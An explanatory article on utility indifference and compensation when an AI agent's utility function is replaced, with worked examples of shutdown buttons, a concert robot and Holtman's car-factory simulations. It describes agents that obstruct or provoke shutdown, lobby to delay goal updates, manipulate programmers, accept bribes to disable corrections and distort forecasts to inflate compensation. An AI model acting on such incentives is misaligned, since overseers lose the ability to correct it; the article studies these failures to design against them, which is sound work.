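# Scale and normalization when an agent is compensated for a change of utility function

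## What is compensation for a change of goal, and why does scale matter?

Compensation for a change of goal is a technique for building artificial agents whose goals people can later replace. These agents act on a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and they prefer whatever has the higher expected number. Suppose designers replace an agent's current utility function, v, with a new one, w. At the moment of the change, they compensate the agent by adding a constant to its utility, chosen so that the agent expects to be as well off as if it had kept v. If the constant is the right size, the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent the change. This condition is usually called indifference.

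Finding the right amount of compensation seems to require comparing v and w. But the numbers in a utility function are partly a matter of convention, just as the same temperature is 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit. So it is far from obvious that 40 on v and 40 on w represent the same amount of value.

### What the numbers in a utility function mean

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella.

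If we call that utility function v and replace it with 3v + 7, the three outcomes are worth 22, 7 and 37. Taking the umbrella now gives 22 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 37 = 19, so the walker still takes it. The margin has grown from 1 to 3, but the preference is no stronger, because multiplying by 3 scales every expected utility equally and adding 7 raises them all by the same amount. Replacing v with av + b, where a is greater than 0, is called a positive affine transformation, and it preserves all the agent's preferences, over gambles as well as certain outcomes.

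Other relabellings do change choices, even when they keep the outcomes in the same order. In the encyclopedia's second version of the example, the utilities are 2 for being wet, 4 for being dry but encumbered, and 8 for being dry with free hands. Leaving the umbrella now has a higher expected utility than taking it, 4.4 against 4. The choice changes because the relative sizes of the gaps have changed. Being dry but encumbered used to lie halfway between the worst outcome and the best, and now lies only a third of the way up.

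John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that these relative gaps are all that an agent's preferences pin down. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various prizes with known probabilities, and it assumes four things about them:

- The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Its preferences never run in a circle.
- For any middling prize, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.
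- Mixing the same third prospect into two lotteries does not reverse the preference between them.

People often violate the last of these, but the agents in this literature satisfy all four by assumption. Such an agent's choices maximise the expected value of some utility function, and that function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates how lotteries measure utility with a holiday example. Somebody prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the odds are adjusted until they find it exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The preferences fix only this proportion, so we can choose any values for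 Amsterdam and Cardiff as long as Cardiff's is higher. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok is 0.75. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4.

That leaves the zero point and the unit free to choose. Adding b moves the zero point, and multiplying by a changes the unit. The LessWrong essay *Pinpointing Utility* recommends stating both explicitly, for instance by taking a normal day as the zero point and the improvement a tasty sandwich makes to it as the unit. Anyone who shares the preferences will then agree on the figure.

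The problem arises when we compare two people. Both may prefer Cardiff to Bangkok to Amsterdam, and both may name the same odds of 3/4, even though Cardiff is a dream come true for one and merely the best of a bad lot for the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their choices over these lotteries don't reveal whose gain would be larger. An agent before and after a change of goal is in much the same position. Its choices under v determine the relative sizes of the gaps within v, and its later choices under w do the same for w, but neither set of choices determines how a gap in v compares with a gap in w.

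### Why designers aim at indifference

An agent that maximises v will usually score better on v if it keeps maximising v, so it will usually rate a change of goal as a change for the worse. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Corrigibility* that such an agent has a default incentive to stop its programmers from altering it, and perhaps to deceive them. This incentive would remain even if the agent understood that the programmers had meant to give it another goal, because it would still judge the correction by its current one. Armstrong (2015) adds in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that an agent that learns its values by asking people questions could steer the answers by choosing whom to ask, when, and in what words.

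*Proper value learning through indifference* (Armstrong, 2014) argues against building an agent that is eager for correction, because nobody knows how an agent with a strong desire to improve its values would go about it, or which route it would find most efficient. Armstrong would make the agent indifferent first, and put any positive desire for better values into a separate component that designers can adjust.

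The analysis by Soares and colleagues of a shutdown button gives eagerness a more definite danger, and it is also the simplest place to see scale at work. Their agent has an ordinary goal while nobody has pressed the button and a shutdown goal once somebody has. Suppose it expects 10 from the ordinary goal, and receives a payoff c for shutting down after a press. If it leaves the programmers alone, they press with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 unit of ordinary utility (so that it gets 9 instead of 10 if no press comes) it can cut that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Its expected utilities are then:

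| What the agent does | Expected utility | With c = 1 | With c = 10 | With c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the programmers alone | 5 + 0.5c | 5.5 | 10 | 55 |
| Obstructs the button | 8.1 + 0.1c | 8.2 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| Provokes a press | 0.9 + 0.9c | 1.8 | 9.9 | 90.9 |

If c is below 7.75, the agent does better by obstructing the programmers than by leaving them alone. If c is above 10.25, it does better by provoking them, which could mean deliberately doing harm until they press the button. Between those values, it leaves them alone only because interfering would lose it more utility than it gained. At exactly 10, it would gain nothing by changing the probability of a press, even if interfering lost it no utility.

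The shutdown goal contains only a preference for shutting down over carrying on. A payoff of 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on expresses that preference, and so does 100 against 0, so the two versions are the same goal when considered alone. But an agent that combines the first version with the ordinary goal tries to prevent the button from being pressed, while an agent that combines the second with it tries to get the button pressed.

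However, indifference is a modest aim. Armstrong concedes that an indifferent agent may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. *Human Control* (2023) describes the method as a finely tuned compensatory reward and notes that it gives the agent no reason to make sure it has received the correct instruction, or to avoid building other agents that resist correction.

### The origin of the idea

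The proposal goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a five-page technical report that begins with a person in a room holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would seize the detonator, or the person, before defecting. Armstrong proposed leaving the AI's beliefs alone and changing its utility function so that it would value being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up. The mechanism needs a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the explosives go off. The correction applies to all the possible worlds that share one history up to that event. For each world where the explosion happens, it subtracts the average utility of the explosion worlds and adds the average utility of the worlds without one. Both groups then have the same average, so the AI's choices before the event do not depend on how probable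 the explosion is. Designers can make this correction without understanding what the AI values, which was much of its appeal. Arbital's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Utility indifference*, credits the report with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, and also notes a later argument that the solution is flawed.

In that report the AI has a single utility function throughout. Both averages come from it, so they share a zero point and a unit. The question of a common scale first came up when Armstrong extended the idea from shutdown to a change of goal, in the 2014 essay and then the 2015 paper. The aim was an agent that acts wholly on v until the change and wholly on w afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call this a seamless transition in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*.

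### A payment on one scale

The 2014 essay introduces compensation with an example that doesn't involve AI. A donor gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation. A friend wants the money to go to Oxfam instead, which the donor thinks does about a tenth as much good per pound. The friend can compensate the donor by giving £9 a day to the malaria charity, because the donor still values the redirected £10 as much as £1 given to that charity. The donor should refuse an offer of £8. If the friend offered £10, the donor would gain the equivalent of £1 and have a reason to seek out friends who make such offers.

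The donor's present values alone determine the worth of the old arrangement, the new one and the payment. The answer therefore stays at £9 however the donor writes the numbers down. If v counts pounds to the malaria charity plus a tenth of the pounds to Oxfam, the old arrangement and the new one with the payment both score 10. On 3v + 7, both score 37.

*Proper value learning through indifference* then extends the reasoning from actions to values, with the example of Gandhi being asked to become a mass murderer. To agree, he would need compensation equal to the difference between what he would bring about as he is and what he would bring about as a murderer, as judged by his current values. How much he would enjoy murdering afterwards does not affect the amount.

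### Two scales in one sum

People have to be compensated with money or changes to the world. An agent with an explicit utility function is easier to satisfy, because its designers can compensate it directly in utility. After its goal changes from v to w, the agent values outcomes by w, and the compensation is added to that value. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the amount as the value the agent expects under the old arrangement minus the value it expects under the new one. Compensating in utility therefore creates a puzzle when the goal itself has changed, because the first value is on v's scale and the second is on w's.

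Suppose the agent expects a utility of 40 on v if it keeps its goal and 5 on w if the goal changes. The payment is the difference, 35. Writing the new goal as 10w expresses the same preferences, but the agent now expects 50, so the payment becomes a charge of 10. If the goal is written as w + 100, the agent expects 105 and the charge is 65. All three versions are the same goal, so the size of the payment, and even its sign, cannot measure how much the agent loses by the change.

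Whether this causes problems depends on which arbitrary feature of the scale is involved. The zero point can cause problems if the compensation ignores it. Armstrong considers the case in which w = v − 10. Changing from v to w would not affect the agent's behaviour, so compensation calculated on the donor's principle, using only v, is zero. But the agent's running total would drop by 10, so it would resist the change. If w were v + 10, it would sacrifice up to 10 units of v to bring the change about. The solution is to subtract the value the agent expects under w, as the compensations of 35, −10 and −65 already do. This works because a constant compensation can cancel any constant added to w.

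A multiplier is harder to cancel. Suppose the agent expects 5 on w because it faces an even gamble between 0 and 10. With the payment of 35, it ends with 35 or 45. Under 10w the gamble is between 0 and 100, and with the charge of 10 it ends with −10 or 90. Both gambles average 40, as they should, but the outcomes of the second are ten times as far apart, and adding a constant can't bring them closer together.

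An agent that acts only on w after the change will behave the same whether its utility is w + 35 or 10w − 10, because the two are positive affine transformations of each other. The width of the range could matter if the agent had to weigh w against something on another scale, such as v or what it would lose by tampering with the change. Somebody then has to choose a unit for w. Rules for choosing it are called normalisation, and philosophers need similar rules to weigh rival moral theories against one another.

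## What does the compensation formula cancel?

*Proper value learning through indifference* considers two ways of calculating the compensation. The first evaluates the change using only the old goal, and fails whenever the two goals have different zero points or units. The second subtracts the value the agent expects under the new goal, which makes the agent indifferent to the change whatever scale the new goal is on.

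### The terms of the formula

The agent maximises U, which is its current goal plus a constant for each earlier change of goal. At the start there are no constants, so U is v. When the goal changes to w, U becomes w plus a new constant and any constants from earlier changes.

The size of the new constant depends on two possible events. The notation v→w stands for the goal changing from v to w, and v→v for the goal staying as v. The upright bar means "given that", so three expectations matter:

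- E(v | v→v) is the value the agent expects on v if its goal stays the same.
- E(v | v→w) is the value it expects on v if its goal changes.
- E(w | v→w) is the value it expects on w if its goal changes.

The event v→v must have a nonzero probability, even though the designers intend the change to happen. If the change were certain, the average over worlds where v→v occurs would be zero divided by zero. Armstrong had pointed out this difficulty in the 2010 report on explosives. The 2014 essay avoids it by sending the instruction through a random process that has a 1 in 10^100 chance of blocking it. In practice the change always goes through, but the agent can still calculate what it would achieve if the instruction were blocked. In the 2015 paper, blocking is permanent, so v→v means that the agent keeps v permanently.

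The random process also prevents the agent from inflating its compensation by controlling when the change happens. *Human Control* gives a version for shutdown without a random process. The compensation is the value expected on the ordinary goal if no shutdown request comes, minus the value expected on the shutdown goal if one does. Suppose the agent has a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of adding 100 to v, and can build a device that triggers a shutdown request whenever the ticket loses. Then the only worlds without a request are those where the ticket wins. The agent expects 100 in those worlds, and the compensation raises all the others to 100. So the agent has a strong incentive to build the device, although the ticket's expected value is only 1.

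The agent gains nothing from the device if the compensation compares requests that get through with requests the random process blocks. A request now comes only after the ticket has lost, so the agent expects nothing from the ticket whether or not the process blocks the request, and the ticket is worth 1 again.

### Judging the change by the old goal

The essay's first attempt sets the payment at

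E(v | v→v) − E(v | v→w).

This is how much the agent loses from the change, measured on v. It would be the right compensation for an agent that went on valuing everything by v, like the donor who accepts £9. But after the change the agent's total includes w, and the compensation is not adjusted for w's scale.

That is why the agent resisted the change to v − 10 and would have paid for the change to v + 10. Changing the unit has the same effect. Suppose the agent expects 10 on v. If w = 2v, the payment is again zero and the total rises to 20, a gain of 10. If w = v/2, the total falls to 5, a loss of 5. The agent would sacrifice up to 5 units of v to get the first change, because the 5 it had left would then count as 10. It would also sacrifice up to 5 to avoid the second, even though it would behave the same way after either change.

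We can work out the leftover incentive in general. After the change the agent expects E(w | v→w) plus the payment, and without the change it expects E(v | v→v). The difference is

E(w | v→w) − E(v | v→w).

These are two scores for the same future, one on each scale. They may happen to be equal, as when w = 2v − 10 and the agent expects 10 on v. But if its prospects improve and it expects 12 on v, the score on w becomes 14 and the incentive returns.

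### Subtracting the value expected on the new goal

The corrected payment is

E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w).

After the change, the running total is w − E(w | v→w) + E(v | v→v), plus any earlier constants. At the moment of the change, the first two terms cancel in expectation, because E(w | v→w) is the expected value of w given the change. That leaves E(v | v→v) plus the earlier constants, which is the total the agent would have expected without the change.

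Now suppose the designers write the new goal as aw + b, with a greater than 0. This is a positive affine transformation of w, so the agent will make the same choices and face the same gambles. The value it expects on the rewritten goal is therefore aE(w | v→w) + b. Subtracting this from the goal itself gives

(aw + b) − (aE(w | v→w) + b) = a(w − E(w | v→w)).

The constant b cancels out. The multiplier a remains, but the quantity it multiplies has an expected value of zero, so the product does too. The agent therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing the change, whatever a and b are. If the expectations are exact, the agent is indifferent even when v and w have no common scale.

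The old goal's scale makes no difference either. If the designers replace v with cv + d, where c is greater than 0, the agent expects cE(v | v→v) + d whether or not they change its goal.

The table compares the two payments for an agent that expects 10 on v. All five new goals express the same preferences as v.

| New goal | Expected value on the new goal | Total if the payment uses only v | Corrected payment | Total with the corrected payment |
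|---|---|---|---|---|
| v − 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| v + 10 | 20 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| 2v | 20 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| v/2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10v | 100 | 100 | −90 | 10 |

The last row comes from the comments on *Proper value learning through indifference*, where a reader checked the formula. The donor had £10 to give away, and donating it was worth 10 under the old goal. The reader changed the goal so that the same donation was worth 100. The formula then subtracted 90, which brought the total back to 10.

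The reader also tried a change that does alter behaviour. In this example, each extra pound to a charity does less good than the one before. Under the old goal, the best split is about £9.09 to the malaria charity and £0.91 to Oxfam, worth 50.45. The new goal makes donations to Oxfam count a hundred times as much, which reverses the best split and makes it worth 504.5. The charge is about 454, so the donor again expects 50.45 after the change.

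Another reader suggested a shorter way to derive the formula, by requiring that a change of goal leave expected utility unchanged. If K is the payment, then E(w | v→w) + K = E(v | v→v), and the corrected payment is the only solution. Armstrong agreed. The essay itself suggests that this could be seen as the defining property of the approach, since the agent can never gain expected utility by influencing its own values.

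The same holds over a series of changes. Suppose an agent expects 40 on v and 5 on w. When its goal changes from v to w, it receives 35, which keeps its total at 40. Good luck then raises what it expects on w to 8, and its total to 43. If its goal now changes to a third one, x, on which it expects 200, the new constant is 8 − 200 = −192, and its total is still 200 − 192 + 35 = 43.

The formula conserves expected utility, which is a weaker property than some readers had hoped for. A rational agent that knows what it will believe tomorrow should believe it today. One commenter pointed out that a compensated agent does not treat its values this way, because it acts on v today even when it knows that it will have goal w tomorrow. Armstrong replied that the formula guarantees only that the agent doesn't care about the change.

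### Why a fixed payoff is not enough

Soares and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for their shutdown agent, which is to set the payoff for shutting down equal to the highest ordinary utility the agent can get if nobody presses the button. In the earlier example that payoff is 10, and the agent then has nothing to gain from a press.

A fixed payoff for shutdown can become out of date. If a setback reduces what the agent expects from its ordinary goal to 6, a payoff of 10 gives it an incentive to get the shutdown button pressed. Compensation avoids this because it depends on what the agent expects from its ordinary goal at the time of the press. If the shutdown goal gives a payoff of c, the compensation is 6 − c and the total is 6, whatever c is.

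Compensation also makes tampering less attractive. In the earlier example, the agent could give up 1 unit of ordinary utility to make a press more likely. With a fixed payoff of 10, it then expected 9.9, because the press would usually restore what it had given up. With compensation, it expects 9 whether or not the press comes, so it loses the full unit by tampering.

### The theorem of 2015

Armstrong stated the result as a theorem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*. The agent acts purely on v before the change and purely on w afterwards, and it gains no utility by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof uses three lemmas.

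The first concerns an agent that can choose which new goal it will receive, say w or x, without any loss to v. If it gets w, the part of its total that depends on w is w − E(w | v→w), which has an expected value of zero. The corresponding part for x also has an expected value of zero. The remaining term, E(v | v→v), is the same in both cases, so the agent is indifferent between the two goals. If x is v itself, the agent is indifferent between changing and staying as it is. The lemma applies to any pair of goals, so x could also be 10w + 100, which makes the result about scale a special case.

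A reader commenting on *Proper value learning through indifference* asked what would stop an AI from manipulating its programmers into replacing a goal that is hard to satisfy with an easy one that gives a very high score. The formula removes the motive because it subtracts the high score that the agent expects.

The second lemma is about preparation. Suppose the agent expects 40 on v and 5 on w, and can do something now that would raise the 5 to 25 without affecting v. Its compensation would fall from 35 to 15, so the total would be 40 either way. The agent therefore has no reason to prepare for its new goal, and if preparing lowered its expected v even slightly, it would refuse.

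The third lemma shows that the agent plans for v as if it were going to keep v, even when it knows that its goal will change. Suppose it can gain 3 units of v by acting now or 8 by acting later, but not both, and the change will come in between. The agent will wait, even though by then it will no longer care about v and so will never collect the 8. Waiting is the better choice because E(v | v→v) is the value the agent would have achieved by keeping v, which includes the 8.

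Together, the lemmas imply that before each change, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected value on its current goal, conditional on the change failing. One commenter on the 2014 essay objected that this amounts to giving the agent a wildly false belief. Armstrong answered that the agent knows the change is coming but has nothing to gain by using that knowledge.

Armstrong acknowledges that the agent will still sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain on its present goal. It would even accept a bet that gave it 1 unit of v if the random process blocked the change and took everything it owned if the change went through. The agent would almost certainly lose this bet, but the loss would come only after a successful change, where the compensation cancels it.

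It may seem odd to speak of one agent maximising a total whose contents change. *Indifference utility functions* removes the oddity by writing the whole arrangement as a single utility function, fixed from the start:

(1 − I)v + I(w + C).

The indicator I is 1 if somebody presses the button and the change succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The compensation C is the expected value of v if somebody presses the button and the change fails, minus the expected value of w if somebody presses it and the change succeeds. The agent maximises this one function throughout, and the change of goal is an event in the world that determines which part of the function applies.

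### Compensation for agents that maximise reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a similar theorem for agents that maximise a reward. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people it takes to be adults, then serves drinks. Half the people are adults, and appearance correctly indicates whether a person is an adult two times out of three. A human checks 1% of the people, and the robot loses 1 if the check shows that its wristband decision was wrong. Later, it earns 1 for serving a drink to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for serving somebody without one.

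If only the wristband decisions counted, the robot would do best to trust appearances. Its average loss would be 1/300 per person, compared with 1/200 if it gave everybody a wristband. But the reward for drinks is far larger than either loss, so the robot gives everybody a wristband. It expects a total of 0.99 per person this way, but would expect only about 0.50 if it trusted appearances, because only half the people would get wristbands.

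The remedy is to treat the two jobs as successive goals, with the change coming after the wristband decision. Let v be the reward for wristbands and w the reward for drinks. Just after the change, the robot receives a corrective reward of

V\*(v) − V(w).

V\*(v) is the total reward the robot would expect on v if it followed the best policy for v from then on. V(w) is the total it expects on w under the policy it will actually follow. The robot expects to earn 1 from the drink if the person has a wristband and 0 if not, and the correction subtracts that amount. The wristband decision now depends only on the losses of 1/300 and 1/200, so the robot goes back to trusting appearances. Afterwards it serves drinks to whoever has a wristband, as intended. If a drink earned 1,000 instead of 1, the correction would subtract 1,000, and the robot would behave the same way.

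The proof uses the fact that what an agent expects today is the average of what it might expect tomorrow. Before the change, the robot's expected total includes the reward from w minus the correction it expects for w. These are equal, so they cancel. This leaves only V\*(v), which the robot maximizes by acting on v until the change. After the change, the robot has already received the correction and cannot affect it, so it acts on w. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that the robot would lose nothing by deleting the correction, and suggest cancelling very slightly less than the full value of w to make it more stable.

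*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) applies the same correction to an agent whose reward function people can replace as often as they like through an input terminal. Holtman notes that without the correction, the agent would have an incentive to manipulate people into uploading a function that gave it larger or even infinite rewards. Holtman proves that, in every world the model can represent, the corrected agent always chooses the action it would choose if its present reward function were permanent, as long as the terminal works properly.

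Holtman simulated a car factory run by an agent with and without the correction, at eight levels of lobbying power from 0 to 5. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until the public comes to prefer electric cars and uploads a new function that gives −2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. At each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and use the remaining resources to lobby for a delay. The agent with the correction never lobbied. The agent without it lobbied at every level above zero, and prevented the update altogether when it had enough power.

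Whether the uncorrected agent wants to delay or hasten the update depends on the unit in which the new utility function is written. The agent earns 20 per step from petrol cars before the update and 10 per step from electric cars after it, so it wants a delay. If the public had written the new function as −6 for a petrol car and 3 for an electric one, the preference for electric cars would be the same, but the agent would earn 30 per step after the update and would want it to come early. The correction cancels the motive to delay in the first case and the motive to hasten in the second.

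### What the result assumes

The first condition, which Armstrong states alongside the formula, is that the agent can attain only a bounded amount of utility. Suppose that under w the agent will face a gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. But every prize is finite, and subtracting infinity from a finite prize doesn't leave a usable number.

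The expectations must also match the agent's own forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows how the world works, but add that if its model is wrong, the designers must calculate the correction with that model. Suppose the agent expects 5 on w, while its designers correctly expect 8 and subtract that amount. The agent then expects to be 3 units worse off and has an incentive to resist.

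To forecast E(w | v→w), the agent must also predict how well it will pursue a goal it doesn't yet have. *Proper value learning through indifference* warns that this exposes the formula to Löbian problems, which make it hard for an agent to be sure that its future reasoning will be sound. They are named after Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are sound.

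The mathematical model may also leave out ways for the agent to interfere with the correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) discusses an earlier method that works only if the model excludes the agent and the shutdown signals, and says that Holtman's correction has a similar problem. Holtman's model does include the signal from the terminal, so the objection seems to apply mainly to the model's omission of the agent itself. A real machine might be able to alter itself, and other agents could give it a reason to do so. Armstrong mentions somebody who vows to blow up any AI that has been made indifferent.

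Finally, the agent is indifferent only to changes made through the process its program specifies. Commenters on the 2014 essay worried that the agent would let a saboteur rewrite its goal, or would overwrite the goal on its own to free memory. Armstrong replied that only an approved process, such as a certain kind of conversation with certain people, adds the compensating constant. Any other change would reduce the agent's expected total, so the agent would resist it. The designers therefore have to define the approved process well, without help from the formula, because the essay warns that a stupid rule for changing the agent's goal will change it in stupid ways.

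## When does the unit of the new goal still affect behaviour?

The unit of w drops out of the corrected payment because the payment subtracts exactly the value the agent expects on w. If the designers subtract any other quantity, part of that value stays in the agent's total, measured in whatever unit they chose for w. The agent then has a leftover incentive to cause, prevent or shape the change of goal.

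How much a leftover incentive matters depends on how much utility the agent loses by interfering. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem that rests on assumptions made by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The agent can press a shutdown button, leave it alone, or prevent anybody from pressing it. It reliably prevents a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and reliably causes a press if it prefers what it expects after one. One assumption is that the agent cares about these actions only for their effects, so interfering itself loses it no utility, and a leftover incentive of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 1,000.

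When the agent has to give up some v to interfere, the size of the incentive matters too. An agent that can raise the probability of a change by 0.5 will give up an amount of v up to half its leftover incentive to do so. That is 5 units of v if the incentive is 10, and 0.005 if it is 0.01.

### Cancelling slightly less than the full value

Some leftover incentives are deliberate. To give the agent a reason to keep its correction, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a corrective reward of

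V\*(v) − (1 − ε)V(w),

where ε is a small positive number. The agent also expects V(w) from the new goal itself, so its total is V\*(v) + εV(w). They think that it would probably still act on v before the change and on w afterwards.

How much v the agent will sacrifice to raise its expected value on w depends on the unit of w. Suppose ε is 0.01, and the agent can do something now that will raise its expected value on w by 1,000. The agent will sacrifice up to 10 units of v to do it. If the designers divide w by 1,000, the same action raises the expected value by only 1, and the agent will sacrifice at most 0.01 units of v for it.

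The zero point matters as well. If the designers write the new goal as aw + b, the leftover term becomes ε(aV(w) + b). Suppose an agent expects 5 on w. If the designers write the goal as w, the agent has an incentive of 0.05 to bring the change about. If they write it as w − 100, the agent expects −95 and has an incentive of 0.95 to prevent the change.

The concert robot shows how small ε may have to be. If it gave wristbands to everybody instead of judging by appearance, its expected loss from human checks would rise by 1/600 per person, and the share of people who end up with a wristband would rise from 0.5 to 0.995. If a drink earns 1 and ε is 0.01, the extra wristbands are worth 0.01 × 0.495 = 0.00495 per person, about three times the extra loss, so the robot goes back to giving everybody a wristband. To prevent this, ε must be below 1/297, or below 1/297,000 if a drink earns 1,000.

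Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, tested a similar compromise in an earlier version of the car factory, where people press a button to stop the production of petrol cars. The agent could build a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent, and could choose a sub-agent that obeyed a stop signal or one that ignored it. Both cost the same to build. After the press, an unstoppable line would lower the agent's utility by 20 per step, but the full correction cancelled that loss in advance, so the agent was indifferent between the two. With only nine tenths of the correction, it chose the sub-agent that obeyed the signal, but it also began to lobby for the button to be pressed later.

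Both effects come from the part of w that the correction leaves in place. With nine tenths of the correction, the agent's total after a press is 0.9V(v) + 0.1V(w), so a press changes its total by a tenth of V(w) − V(v). In the factory this difference is negative, so the agent lobbied for a delay. If the designers multiplied w by a large enough number, the difference would be positive and the agent would lobby for an earlier press. Some multiple in between would remove the motive to lobby, but that multiple would change whenever the agent's prospects did.

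### Errors in the forecast

Compensation can also be incomplete by accident. In the earlier example, the agent expected 5 on w but its designers subtracted 8, so it expected to lose 3 units by the change. If they write the goal as aw + b, the agent expects 5a + b and they subtract 8a + b, so b cancels and the expected loss is 3a. The same mistaken forecast therefore produces an expected loss of 0.03 if the goal is w/100, and 300 if it is 100w.

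An error in valuing the old goal is measured on v's scale instead. Armstrong points out in *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* that the compensation depends on odd worlds in which people try to change the agent's goal and fail. They may try again, try to shut the agent down, or panic because something so improbable has happened. Suppose the agent expects 40 on v if nobody attempts a change, but only 25 after a failed attempt. Compensation then leaves it with 25 after a successful change, so it would sacrifice up to 15 units of v to prevent the attempt. Changing the unit of w does not affect this incentive.

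An agent that calculates its own compensation may introduce errors on purpose. *Double indifference is better indifference* considers an agent that can rewrite the module it uses to forecast expected values. If the agent knows its goal will change, it gains by making the module forecast a high value for v and a low value for w. Its only reason not to is that it will need the same module for later decisions.

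*Example of double indifference* illustrates this with a coin. Suppose v is worth 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, and w is the reverse. An agent that thinks the coin is fair forecasts 0.5 for each goal, so its compensation is zero and its expected total is 0.5. It could instead switch to a module that assigns probability 1 to heads. That module would forecast 1 for v and 0 for w, so the compensation would be 1. The agent's present module still forecasts 0.5 for w, so the agent would expect a total of 1.5 from switching.

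If the new goal is aw, the agent gains 0.5 + 0.5a by switching modules, which is 5.5 if a is 10. Reducing a to nearly zero doesn't remove the incentive, because half a unit of the gain comes from inflating the forecast for v.

Distorted forecasts lead to bad decisions, but that loss may not be enough to deter the agent from distorting them. Suppose the example adds a later bet on tails, worth 0.5 in expectation on either goal, which the agent would accept with the honest module and refuse with the distorted one. The agent's total with the honest module rises to 1, but it can still get 1.5 by distorting its forecasts.

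The proposed remedy is a second layer of compensation, which applies when the agent changes its forecasting module. This layer replaces the compensation that the new module would calculate with the amount that the present module would calculate. The agent then has nothing to gain by distorting its forecasts, whatever the unit of w, and it protects the module if it has a bet to decide on later. The agent can still adopt a more accurate module, which it would have no reason to do if the designers made it indifferent to every effect of the replacement.

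The agent could still adopt a bad module early to gain compensation when it switches back, so the compensation for each switch must also subtract the compensation for later ones. *Double indifference is better indifference* adds that ordinary compensation is enough if the agent always expects its next module's forecasts to agree, on average, with its current ones.

### A separate motive to accept correction

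Armstrong suggests in the 2015 paper that a preference for learning values might make sense for an agent that is supposed to learn quickly at first. Adding this preference would destroy the balance that makes the agent indifferent, but the designers could calculate the effect precisely.

Designers who want the agent to prefer approved changes to its goal would have to decide how large that preference should be. Suppose the agent receives a bonus of 5 each time its goal changes through the approved process. It will then sacrifice up to 5 units of v to bring about a change from v to w. The unit of w doesn't affect this first change, because the compensation still cancels the value expected on w, but it does affect the next one. If w counts pounds given to charity, the agent will give up to £5 of donations to have its goal changed again, but only up to 5p if w counts pence.

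Hudson uses a bonus differently. The agent chooses an ordinary action and whether to accept updates to its goal. Before acting, it receives a reward equal to the value the action would have if the agent rejected updates. Accepting updates always adds a constant, δ, to this reward, which leaves the ranking of ordinary actions unchanged.

If the agent calculates exactly, any positive δ is enough, because it only has to break a tie. A trained agent would estimate these values imperfectly, so δ would have to be larger than the errors. If the errors are around 0.1, a δ of 1 is more than enough. If the designers multiply the goal by 100 but keep δ at 1, the errors grow to around 10 and can outweigh δ.

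Designers can also give an agent an incentive to protect its correction mechanism. In one of Holtman's simulations, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it will disable the correction. The agent refused 4 cars and accepted 6. After Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for altering the reward function, the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. The bribe required rose by 5,000 cars because each car was worth 2. If each had been worth 200, the same penalty would have raised it by only 50 cars.

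Holtman warns that a very large penalty can also be dangerous, because the agent might spend heavily on protection against giant meteorites or give in to threats that are barely credible. For example, it should hand over two cars, worth 4 in total, to anyone who has more than a 1 in 2,500 chance of carrying out a threat to alter its reward function.

Ranking the two considerations would avoid the need for a number. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility does not depend on the agent's task. With non-Archimedean utilities, one consideration can outrank another so that no amount of the lesser one makes up for a loss of the greater. The designers would have to be careful about what they ranked first, because an agent that put being corrected above everything else would abandon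 its whole task for a slightly better chance of correction.

### Payments fixed in advance or calculated too late

Designers might try to balance the two goals beforehand instead of calculating compensation at the time of the change. Holtman tried this in the factory by varying the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5. At 1.5 and below, the agent lobbied for a later press. At 2.5 and above, it lobbied for an earlier one. It did not lobby at 2, where an electric car after the press was worth as much as a petrol car before it. This balance depends on the scale of w relative to v, so rescaling w alone upsets it. Waiting until the press to choose the reward would not help, because the agent could then lobby over the choice.

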